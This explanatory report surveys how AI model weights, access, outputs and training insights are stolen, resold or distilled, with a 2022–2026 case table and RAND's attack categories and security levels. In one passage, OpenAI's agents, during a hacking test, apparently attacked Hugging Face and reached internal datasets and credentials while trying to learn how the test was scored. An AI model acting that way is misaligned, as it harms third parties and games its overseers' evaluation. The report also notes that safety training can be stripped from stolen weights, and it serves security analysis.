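# Illicit markets and state-sponsored theft as channels for spreading AI model weights and capabilities

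## What can be stolen or resold from an AI company?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable AI models on their own servers and sell access to them over the internet. Illicit markets and state-sponsored theft are two channels through which those models, or some of their capabilities, reach people the companies never agreed to serve. A spy may copy a model's files, a firm may train its own model on the output of a competitor's model, a trader may resell logins, and an engineer may take a training method to a new employer. Each takes something valuable from the company, but what they obtain varies widely, and so do the company's options afterwards.

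### Weights, training and running a model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips run huge amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights until its predictions are good. Further training makes it a useful assistant, and after that the weights normally stay fixed. To answer a request, a computer loads the weights and does arithmetic with them, which is called inference. According to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), the weights of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. A file that size is awkward to smuggle out over a network, but it would fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

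Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). These prices are out of date, but the gap between them explains why someone would steal a model's weights, since the thief gets the trained model without paying to train it. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the hardware to run the model and its architecture. Models of this size need powerful servers. The architecture specifies how the weights fit together, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

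Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the weights of a closed model stay with its developer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind closed frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability available at the time. The real gain from stealing a closed model is therefore whatever it can do that a free download cannot.

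Customers of a closed model use it through a website, an app or an API, the interface through which software sends requests to the provider's servers and gets answers back. The weights stay on those servers. This arrangement gives the provider most of its safeguards, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts, and the power to ban a customer. None of these apply to someone running their own copy of the weights. The only safeguard in the weights themselves is training that makes the model refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon, and this can be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises several studies in which researchers who had a model's weights undid its safety training cheaply. In practice, then, whoever holds the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

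### Four things that can change hands

It is useful to distinguish four things that can be stolen or resold from an AI company: the weights, access to the running model, the model's outputs, and algorithmic insights, meaning a developer's unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models. Official language tends to group these together. H.R. 8283, a bill in the U.S. Congress, puts both weights and architectures under "unauthorized acquisition of model capabilities." AI companies have other secrets too, but a thief who has only those is still far from a working model. Toner includes training datasets and chip designs among them, and Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, adds product plans and customer data.

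Take an imaginary closed model, Heron, and send it down each route:

- **Weights.** An intruder copies the Heron file to servers abroad. The maker's own copy works exactly as before, while the intruder can now run Heron, retrain it to drop its refusals, or pass the file on.
- **Access.** A reseller opens a hundred Heron accounts under false names and relays requests from customers in a country where the maker does not sell. The customers get the real Heron until the maker closes the accounts.
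- **Outputs.** A rival firm puts a few million questions to Heron, keeps the answers, and uses them as training material for a model of its own, a practice known as distillation.
- **Algorithmic insights.** A researcher on the Heron team changes jobs and explains to her new colleagues the trick that halved the cost of training. No file has moved, and the new employer still has a model to build.

| What changes hands | Can the owner revoke it? | Do safeguards survive? | What hardware does the taker need? | Does the owner notice? | How complete is the capability? |
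|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Refusals last until the holder removes them; filters, monitoring and bans stay behind | Servers able to run the model | Possibly not for years | The whole model, as it stood on the day of the theft |
| Access to the running model | Yes, account by account | Refusals and filters do; monitoring and bans hit the reseller, not the user | An ordinary computer | It sees the traffic, often not the person behind it | The whole model, while access lasts and if the reseller is honest |
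| Outputs | It can stop further collection, not recall answers already given | Not reliably | Enough to train a model | Sometimes, from the pattern of requests | Partial |
| Algorithmic insights | No | An idea carries none | Enough to train a model, plus data and skilled staff | Often not | Nothing to run at first; possibly better models for years |

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), argues that stolen weights give the thief something to use at once, whereas a stolen insight gives the capacity to build several generations of models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people's ratings of a model's answers are used to train it further. An adversary who had learned of it before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then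 on. A training method is of little use to a thief without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, although the thief could still sell it to someone better equipped. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley drew a similar distinction in a letter to nine AI companies, writing that taking weights is less like stealing a blueprint than like stealing the finished product (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

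Dave Banerjee expects someone who steals a model's weights to learn its architecture but little else about how the developer made it. He argues this in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he labels hastily written. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a thief could learn slightly more, noting that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them.

Toner also told the Senate that distillation, which uses a model's outputs, cannot take the whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, most often by supplying training data. It is unclear from public evidence how much this has helped any particular company. RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China* reports a warning from Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, that distilled models can lose the original's safeguards. That seems right, because a firm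 that trains on another model's answers chooses which ones to use and need not include the refusals.

Providers have difficulty cutting off resold access to their models. Zilan Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes the Chinese trade in "transfer stations", proxies that relay customers' requests to a closed model. The provider sees only the proxy. When it bans an account, the merchants who supplied that account stay in business, and Qian reports that a new proxy can be running within hours. Customers can't tell for certain which model is answering, so some pay for a frontier model and get a cheaper one.

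It is hard to know whether an owner would notice the theft of its weights. RAND found that most advanced intrusions, in any industry, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed added that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Banerjee suggests that developers train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious service. This works only if the thief offers the stolen model to the public, which a state that wanted it for its own use would have no reason to do.

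### Who takes, who sells and who buys

Intelligence services have the most patience and the widest choice of methods. RAND's scale of attackers runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Besides hacking a company, states at the upper end can bribe or blackmail its employees, tap its communications, or get their own agents hired.

Outputs and insights may be as useful as weights to rival companies that want to catch up. Some of these companies have state backing, but outsiders often cannot tell which. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of large-scale distillation, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. Awareness would not mean that the government directed or funded the work. If Google is right, the practice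 is not limited to China. Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft* quotes a Google report that attributes extraction attempts to "private sector entities all over the world" and to researchers.

People dispute whether a rival of this sort counts as a malicious actor. The three agencies used the word "malicious". Toner told the Senate that distillation is "not inherently nefarious", since Google distils its own large models into its cheaper Flash versions and academics routinely distil other companies' models. In the Chinese cases, Toner said, the American companies had identified a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter. The agencies also called the technique legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, and objected to the misused accounts, the proxies and the evasion of controls.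 People also disagree about whether the spread of AI capability is a bad thing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call that question highly contested for general improvements and decline to take a side. Whether people see the rival as a thief or as a competitor that broke a contract may depend on whether they care more about an American lead or about cheap, widely available models.

Criminals who use AI want help with fraud, blackmail or break-ins, and for most of that, access to a running model with few checks on its use is enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that such misuse is well documented but that systematic data on how common it is remain scarce. It also cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations.

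Other criminals are interested only in selling access to the model. Some register accounts in bulk under false identities, and some pay for them with stolen credit cards. When the accounts, access keys or computing power belong to a victim, the trade is called LLM-jacking. According to Qian, hardly anyone runs the whole operation, from creating false identities to selling to customers, and most participants handle only one or two steps.

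Many of the buyers at the end of that chain are students and programmers. Qian also lists professors, other tech workers and hobbyists. These buyers want a better coding assistant than they can otherwise get, at a price they can afford, in a country where the provider refuses to sell. They are breaking the provider's rules, but it would be an exaggeration to call them malicious. Qian's profiles come from informal conversations, so they identify the kinds of buyers but not the proportion of each.

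Insiders can belong to any of these groups. An employee with legitimate access may work for a foreign state, sell to a competitor, act under threat, or simply change jobs. Brundage points out that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. An insight can be as short as a sentence, according to Toner, and network monitoring can't stop someone from remembering it.

### Four grades of evidence

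Claims about AI theft have very different backing, and it helps to sort them into four grades before looking at any particular case.

The firmest evidence is a court finding, because a judge or jury has tested it. In January 2026 a US jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, guilty of systematically taking confidential files. Toner told the Senate that Ding was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Such findings are rare, and each establishes only what one defendant did.

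An official accusation is a government's statement on the record. Examples are the September advisory from the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the White House memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Governments can draw on intelligence that nobody else has, but they also have policies to defend and may keep the underlying evidence secret. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

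Reports by AI companies and security firms come next. Anthropic, for instance, reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic is well placed to know because it holds the logs, but it also decided which exchanges to count as distillation, and it competes with the companies it named. Official accusations may draw on such reports, and when they do, the two do not independently confirm each other.

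Conjecture, the weakest grade, is informed reasoning without direct proof. One example is Chinese developers' assertion that some proxy operators save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Qian finds this commercially plausible but says that systematic harvesting and sale remain unverified. Banerjee's figure of $100 million or more for what a state might pay for stolen weights is also conjecture, and he doubts it himself.

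## What has actually been taken from AI companies so far?

Nobody outside the companies, except perhaps a few intelligence services, knows how often anyone has tried to steal the weights of the leading AI models. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alexandra Alper of Reuters, who reported on the letters, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had described many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights.

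The companies did not immediately comment to Reuters, and as of mid-November 2026 there was no sign of a public reply. A full reply would be surprising, because describing a failed attack reveals something about a company's defences to the next attacker, and admitting to a successful one alarms customers and investors. That summer, dozens of members of Congress had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about a different set of security lapses. Rep. Greg Casar, in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), complained that both companies had sent some information but neither had been as open as the members had asked.

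Khanna warned that a hostile group holding the weights of an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that China could wipe out the American lead in AI by stealing them. At a hearing of Khanna's committee, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified that the United States could not protect its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to take them, according to exchanges published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. Both men were describing what could happen, so their statements are not evidence that any weights have been stolen.

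The public record consists of leaked files, company notices, journalism and court cases. It includes three leaks of complete weights, all before 2025, and a 2026 hosting-company breach that affected unfinished models. It contains no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's complete weights.

### Weights that escaped

In October 2022 an intruder broke into the online code repositories of NovelAI, a small American company that sold a service for writing stories and drawing anime pictures. The company announced the breach almost at once and acknowledged that it had lost proprietary software and source code. The intruder also took the weights of its image model, which soon circulated on the anonymous message board 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing large files directly between users' computers. Hobbyists ran the model on their own graphics cards and blended its weights into new anime models.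 NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so the leak released the company's improvements to an open model.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights, and offered the files to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a torrent of the files on 4chan. That person didn't need to break into Meta, and had presumably received the weights from the company or from another recipient. Within days programmers had the smaller versions running on laptops. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain about how little Meta had done to control the release. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, and the leaked model lost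 most of its value.

Mistral, a French developer, lost a model through a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and enthusiasts noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The copy was quantised, meaning its weights had been rounded to make the file smaller. Mensch said it also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. In a comment on the download page, he suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

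No public account links these leaks to a state or a criminal market. The people who posted the files gave them away, mostly to hobbyists, though an intelligence service or a fraudster could also download a circulating torrent undetected. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders before the leaks, which the makers of today's closed models avoid doing. These leaks are therefore a poor guide to how a spy would get at a frontier model now.

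### Unfinished models at Fireworks

The closest publicly known case in 2026 was at a supplier, Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models on its own servers for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials to access customers' secrets (the passwords and keys that let one program log in to another). The secrets were stored in the settings of jobs that customers had set up to evaluate models. At that point, Fireworks had found no evidence that the intruder had accessed any models or training data.

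On 9 November, Fireworks revised its statement to say that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's detailed timeline, describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights.

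A separate intrusion followed on 24 October. Attackers reached Fireworks' research machines through an outside cloud company that hosted them and ran their own program on the machines, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the attackers took tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

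Fireworks has not publicly identified whose incomplete models were affected, and "impact" could mean that the intruder copied them or only that the intruder could open them. Since the company runs and adapts open-weight models, they were most likely customers' unfinished adaptations. Stealing one would hurt the customer, but it would do little to spread frontier capabilities, because anyone can already download the underlying model.

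The motive also suggests that weights were not the target. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the investigators blamed the first intrusion on a well-known criminal group that works for money. According to David, Fireworks connected the activity to the sale of stolen access to language models. Such a group can sell an API key the same day, but it could sell half a model only to a buyer able to finish it. Claims Journal reports that Fireworks did not identify who was behind the second intrusion.

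The losses spread to the company's customers. Uber reported that an attacker had used a supplier's valid credentials to read driving-licence data, and that its own alerts had not gone off. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, traced its own breach to a key it had issued to Fireworks. The key gave access to records of its coding agents' work, some of which contained further credentials. An attacker used those credentials to plant a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Cursor's systems distributed the extension for about 11 hours. Notion found that the exposed data included transcripts of customers' chats with its AI. David points out that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all of these incidents.

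Unauthorised use of a restricted model is a different kind of loss. In April 2026, the newsletter AI Engineering Signal (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company had offered only to selected organisations. The newsletter item gives no indication that anyone copied the weights, and it doesn't identify the users or explain how they got in or what they did. This is too little information to support the newsletter's view that such a leak defeats the argument for restricting powerful models.

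### Break-ins that reportedly stopped short of the weights

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach more than a year later in an article summarised by GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. According to the Times, the hacker took details from the discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

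Some OpenAI employees concluded that if one person acting alone could get in, China could too. The company had an obvious interest in treating the breach as minor, and its reassurance about the models, which may well be true, rests on its own investigation. The hacker could also have picked up algorithmic insights from the forum where researchers discussed their work, but the public account doesn't establish whether that happened.

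In November 2025 OpenAI also disclosed a breach at a supplier, Mixpanel, which it used to analyse visits to its website for API customers. The exposed data included users' approximate locations, browsers and account identifiers. The breach compromised users' privacy but did not help anyone obtain a model. OpenAI reported no effect outside Mixpanel's own systems and stopped using the company.

#### Hacktron at OpenAI

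In July 2026, three researchers from the security start-up Hacktron AI got from OpenAI's public developer forum to an internal code repository in less than 72 hours. Infobae reports that they started with a malicious image, spent less than $3,000 on AI tools and received a $6,500 reward from OpenAI. They described themselves as three guys with subscriptions to Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex.

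Companies offer such rewards, known as bug bounties, to outsiders who report security flaws rather than exploit or sell them. A payment suggests that OpenAI accepted the finding as real. Hacktron, a security start-up, had good reason to stress how quick and cheap the job was, because such stories attract customers. The time and cost figures come from an account favourable to the intruders, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

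A code repository deserves more attention than the size of the reward implies. Depending on its contents, it can show how a developer trains its models, even if no weights are stored with it. Infobae does not describe what this repository held, so the case proves that outsiders got in but not that they found algorithmic insights.

#### Cathedral at Anthropic

Three months later Cathedral, a start-up only a few months old, got into internal systems at Anthropic. Former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, founded the company, which sells cyber operations to the US government. Its researchers first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack business software that Anthropic buys from other companies for sales and administration, and within 12 hours the agents found a way in. Cathedral reported its findings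 to Anthropic in early October, and the Washington Post published the story on 26 October.

The two companies agree that the break-in happened but disagree about how far it reached. Cathedral claimed in its draft report to have found routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack (an office chat program), including some about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said the exposed data were contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners, and denied that Cathedral had reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm Cathedral's list.

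According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme by failing to disclose everything it had done. Inc. Russia adds that Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security and had found no sign of anyone else using the same flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice.

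Both companies had a financial interest in their version of events. Cathedral has raised $160 million and has contracts with three federal agencies. It sells protection, so a frightening report is good advertising for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to play down the incident.

The most useful assessment probably comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition and a former director of Stanford's Internet Observatory, who reviewed the findings for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better. His review supports the claim that the hole was serious, but it does not show that attackers could have reached the weights.

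Infobae's columnist concludes from these cases that an AI laboratory is really two companies, one that builds the model and guards it closely, and another that pays salaries and schedules meetings with ordinary business software. I find half of this convincing, because the intruders did come in through the ordinary business side.

There is less evidence that the protections around the weights stopped the attacks. Cathedral's failure against Anthropic's own software is mild evidence that they did, but no public account describes Hacktron or Cathedral seriously trying to steal the weights. Ordinary company systems can also contain information useful to a thief. If an algorithmic insight can fit in a sentence, as Toner told the Senate, it can fit in a chat message. The AI newsletter thezvi called the access to Anthropic's Slack the scariest of the recent hacks for a similar reason, but noted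 that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks so far.

### Attacks on the companies in between

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack in July that an autonomous AI system carried out from beginning to end. The system reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. OpenAI later reported that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. This admission is more believable than most company statements because it embarrassed OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. No state or criminal market was involved.

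Criminals were behind many of the incidents that followed in the autumn, though how many is uncertain. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had disclosed security incidents between October and early November. Fireworks was the earliest on the list. In several cases the attackers wanted keys to AI models, which they could use or resell at the victim's expense. Zeabur announced that it would close because of its incident, and Northflank told customers to assume that intruders had seen every key they had stored with it.

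Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame a single group. It counted only disclosed intrusions, so its total leaves out any that companies didn't notice or chose not to announce. The wave does show that criminals have found it worthwhile to target companies that hold other people's API keys. Anyone with such a key can use a frontier model without having to steal or run one.

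The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole customers' prompts from three companies that run AI models for others. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many such companies, responded by removing 125 connections from the list it offers to customers who want none of their data stored. A prompt may contain a business's secrets but not the model itself, and the victims were mainly the people who wrote the prompts.

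### Insiders and alleged spies

The best-established case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material and uploaded them to his personal cloud account, without any hacking. Prosecutors said he pasted text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which made the copying harder to spot. The documents contained valuable secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a single supercomputer for training and running models, but no model weights.

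Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. A San Francisco jury later convicted him of all fourteen. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10.

Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors must show that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls or directs. They do not have to show that a government recruited him, paid him or received the files. In Ding's case, the Justice Department pointed to his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, and to evidence that he meant to help two entities under Chinese government control develop a supercomputer and AI chips. The verdict therefore links Ding's intentions to the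 Chinese state, but it does not establish that Chinese intelligence ran him as an agent. He was also setting up his own AI company in China while still employed by Google, which suggests that he had commercial motives too.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer. Infobae reports that he is accused of hiding a recording device in the USB port of a television in an executive meeting room, and of asking ChatGPT how to build it. *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes a Saudi citizen arrested that month for bugging an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco, evidently the same man. No court has tested the allegations. His nationality does not show whether a government was involved, and neither report describes evidence of a foreign employer or of what the recordings contained. If the accusation is true, the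 device probably captured plans and conversations, which may have included unpublished research. It could not have captured model weights, which are files of several terabytes that a microphone cannot record.

There is much less evidence for the reported case of an Nvidia executive. The newsletter thezvi described an executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as a Chinese spy in a single line. The claim should count as unverified unless court papers or an official statement support it. Even a proven case might have nothing to do with another company's model weights, since Nvidia's most sensitive secrets concern chips.

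Companies have taken some disputes over departing employees to civil court. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge found that the complaint against OpenAI did not describe misconduct by OpenAI itself and dismissed it, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

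A civil complaint gives only one party's account, and xAI was already in court with OpenAI over other matters. The suits are still worth including because they concern movement between two American companies in the same region. Engineers may legitimately use general skills they learned in an old job, but it is legally hard to determine where those skills end and the former employer's secrets begin.

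### What CrowdStrike's 58% counts

eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) reports that hackers linked to China accounted for more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies. CrowdStrike, a large American security firm, published the figure in June 2026. Because it measures intrusions, the figure can make state theft of AI look much better documented than it is.

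The 58% covers only intrusions that CrowdStrike attributes to a state and regards as targeted, so it excludes ordinary crime. Because it is a share, it does not show how many intrusions Chinese hackers carried out. It could rise in a year when they carried out fewer, if intrusions by other states' hackers fell by a larger proportion.

The 58% figure covers intrusions at technology companies in general, not just AI developers. An intrusion at a maker of office software counts the same as one at OpenAI, even if the hackers only wanted access to the software maker's customers. CrowdStrike lists such access among the apparent motives, along with intellectual property and AI capabilities. Intrusions are counted regardless of what the hackers took, so the figure could include several thefts of model weights or none.

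CrowdStrike counts only the attacks it detects, and it sells protection against the groups it describes, but its figure is still reasonable evidence that Chinese state hackers take a strong interest in the industry. The firm named five China-linked groups that attacked technology companies more than any other sector. One group tried common passwords against more than 340 organisations, most of them American.

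According to the same report, criminal brokers who sell access to other people's networks advertised access to 277 technology companies, nearly 30% more than a year earlier. The advertisements don't prove that the access worked, and eWeek does not report how many of the 277 were AI companies. Still, a thief may be able to buy initial access to a technology company's network.

### The public record, case by case

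| Date | Target | What was taken | Who | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and supercomputers | Linwei Ding, an employee | Court finding |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | Source code and the weights of an image model | Unknown intruder | Company report; the files became public |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details from a staff forum | A private individual, in OpenAI's view | Press report drawing on insiders |
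| March 2023 | Meta | LLaMA weights | Unknown, probably someone with approved access or a contact of theirs | The leak is certain; the source is conjecture |
| January 2024 | Mistral | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee | Company report |
| 2025 | xAI | Confidential files about Grok, allegedly | Xuechen Li, a former engineer | Allegation in a civil suit |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, through Mixpanel | Limited data about API users | Unknown intruder | Company report |
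| April 2026 | Anthropic | Use of the restricted Mythos model | Unidentified users | Second-hand press report |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Access to an internal code repository; no theft reported | Hacktron researchers | Press report of the intruders' account |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face | Access to internal datasets and credentials | OpenAI's AI agents, probably | Reports by both companies |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Access to sales, personnel and IT systems; Slack messages, according to Cathedral | Cathedral | Company report for part; the intruder's claim for the rest |
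| October 2026 | OpenAI | Recordings from a meeting room, allegedly | An OpenAI engineer | Official accusation |
| October 2026 | Fireworks AI | Keys, billing data and datasets; incomplete models affected | A criminal group in the first intrusion; unnamed in the second | Company report |
| October to November 2026 | At least 14 AI platforms, including Fireworks | Often keys to AI models | Several groups, possibly | Security firm's count |
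| Reported in 2026 | Nvidia | Not established | An unnamed executive | Unverified newsletter report |
| Reported in November 2026 | Three AI hosting companies | Customers' prompts | Unidentified attackers | Press report of researchers' findings |

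## How could weights be stolen, and what would it take to protect them?

Much of the debate about protecting weights uses terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study. It lists 38 ways someone might steal a frontier model's weights, sorted into nine categories, and defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security. When a company or researcher refers to "SL3" or "SL5", they normally mean RAND's levels.

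### Nine categories of attack

RAND included a method on the list if there was evidence that a real attack had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Each category has at least one public precedent.

| Category | What the attacker does | A precedent RAND cites |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Uses a software flaw to make a computer obey the attacker | Spies used four unknown flaws to get into iPhones belonging to staff of Kaspersky, a security company |
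| Compromising existing credentials | Logs in with a real user's password or key | An intruder got into Uber in 2022 through targeted deception alone |
| Undermining the access control system | Corrupts the mechanism that checks who may enter | In 2011 attackers issued false certificates through DigiNotar, a company that vouched for websites' identities, and exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranian users' Google accounts |
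| Bypassing the main security system | Finds a route the security team overlooked | Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public in 2023 |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploits AI software, or works backwards from a model's answers | Researchers recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API requests |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Listens in, or reaches a network with no outside connection | The security company ESET identified 17 families of malicious software that crossed to isolated networks on USB devices |
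| Unauthorised physical access | Gets to the machines in person | Attackers posing as night cleaners fitted devices that record typing at a Japanese bank's London office |
| Supply chain attacks | Corrupts a product or service the target buys | Intruders used software from SolarWinds to reach companies such as Microsoft and several US government departments |
| Human intelligence | Recruits, bribes or threatens people, or plants an employee | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade |

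Only the researchers who queried OpenAI's models were trying to get weights, and they obtained a small part of them. In the other cases, the methods worked against banks, governments and large technology companies, some of which spend heavily on security, but that doesn't establish how often the same methods would work against an AI developer.

A real theft would probably combine several categories of attack. Someone posing as a cleaner might steal a password and use it to get into a server that holds a forgotten backup copy of the weights. RAND warns that extra spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with flawless software could still lose its weights to a spy it had hired.

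### How RAND judged what attackers can do

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior people at frontier AI companies. With their help, it scored the feasibility of each method from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5).

Each score estimates how likely a single operation using that method is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's odds above the score, and stronger security lowers them.

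The scores are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The authors combined these responses into what they call a "center of mass" of opinion and discarded any claim contradicted by known attacks. They then showed the experts the draft scores and held workshops to debate them.

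The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, recruited employees, tampered supplies and anything that only states are known to do. Their views on whether an attacker could reconstruct a model's weights from its answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The scores are therefore least reliable for states, the attackers that worry governments most. RAND thinks that if the scores are wrong, they are probably too low, because the most advanced attacks seldom become public.

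The exercise is still useful to companies because RAND found eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for amateurs and criminals but feasible for states. A security team that has only dealt with criminals may never have considered them.

### Five levels of security

Each security level should stop the matching class of attacker and includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
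|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack everyone at once (OC1) | A second check at login, records of who opened what, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target (OC2) | Weights only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and disloyal employees (OC3) | One central store for weights, software that hinders copying, approval by several people, an insider programme |
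| SL4 | Standard operations of leading intelligence services, which the top states can run over 100 times a year (OC4) | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, staged attempts to steal the weights |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that of Top Secret material |

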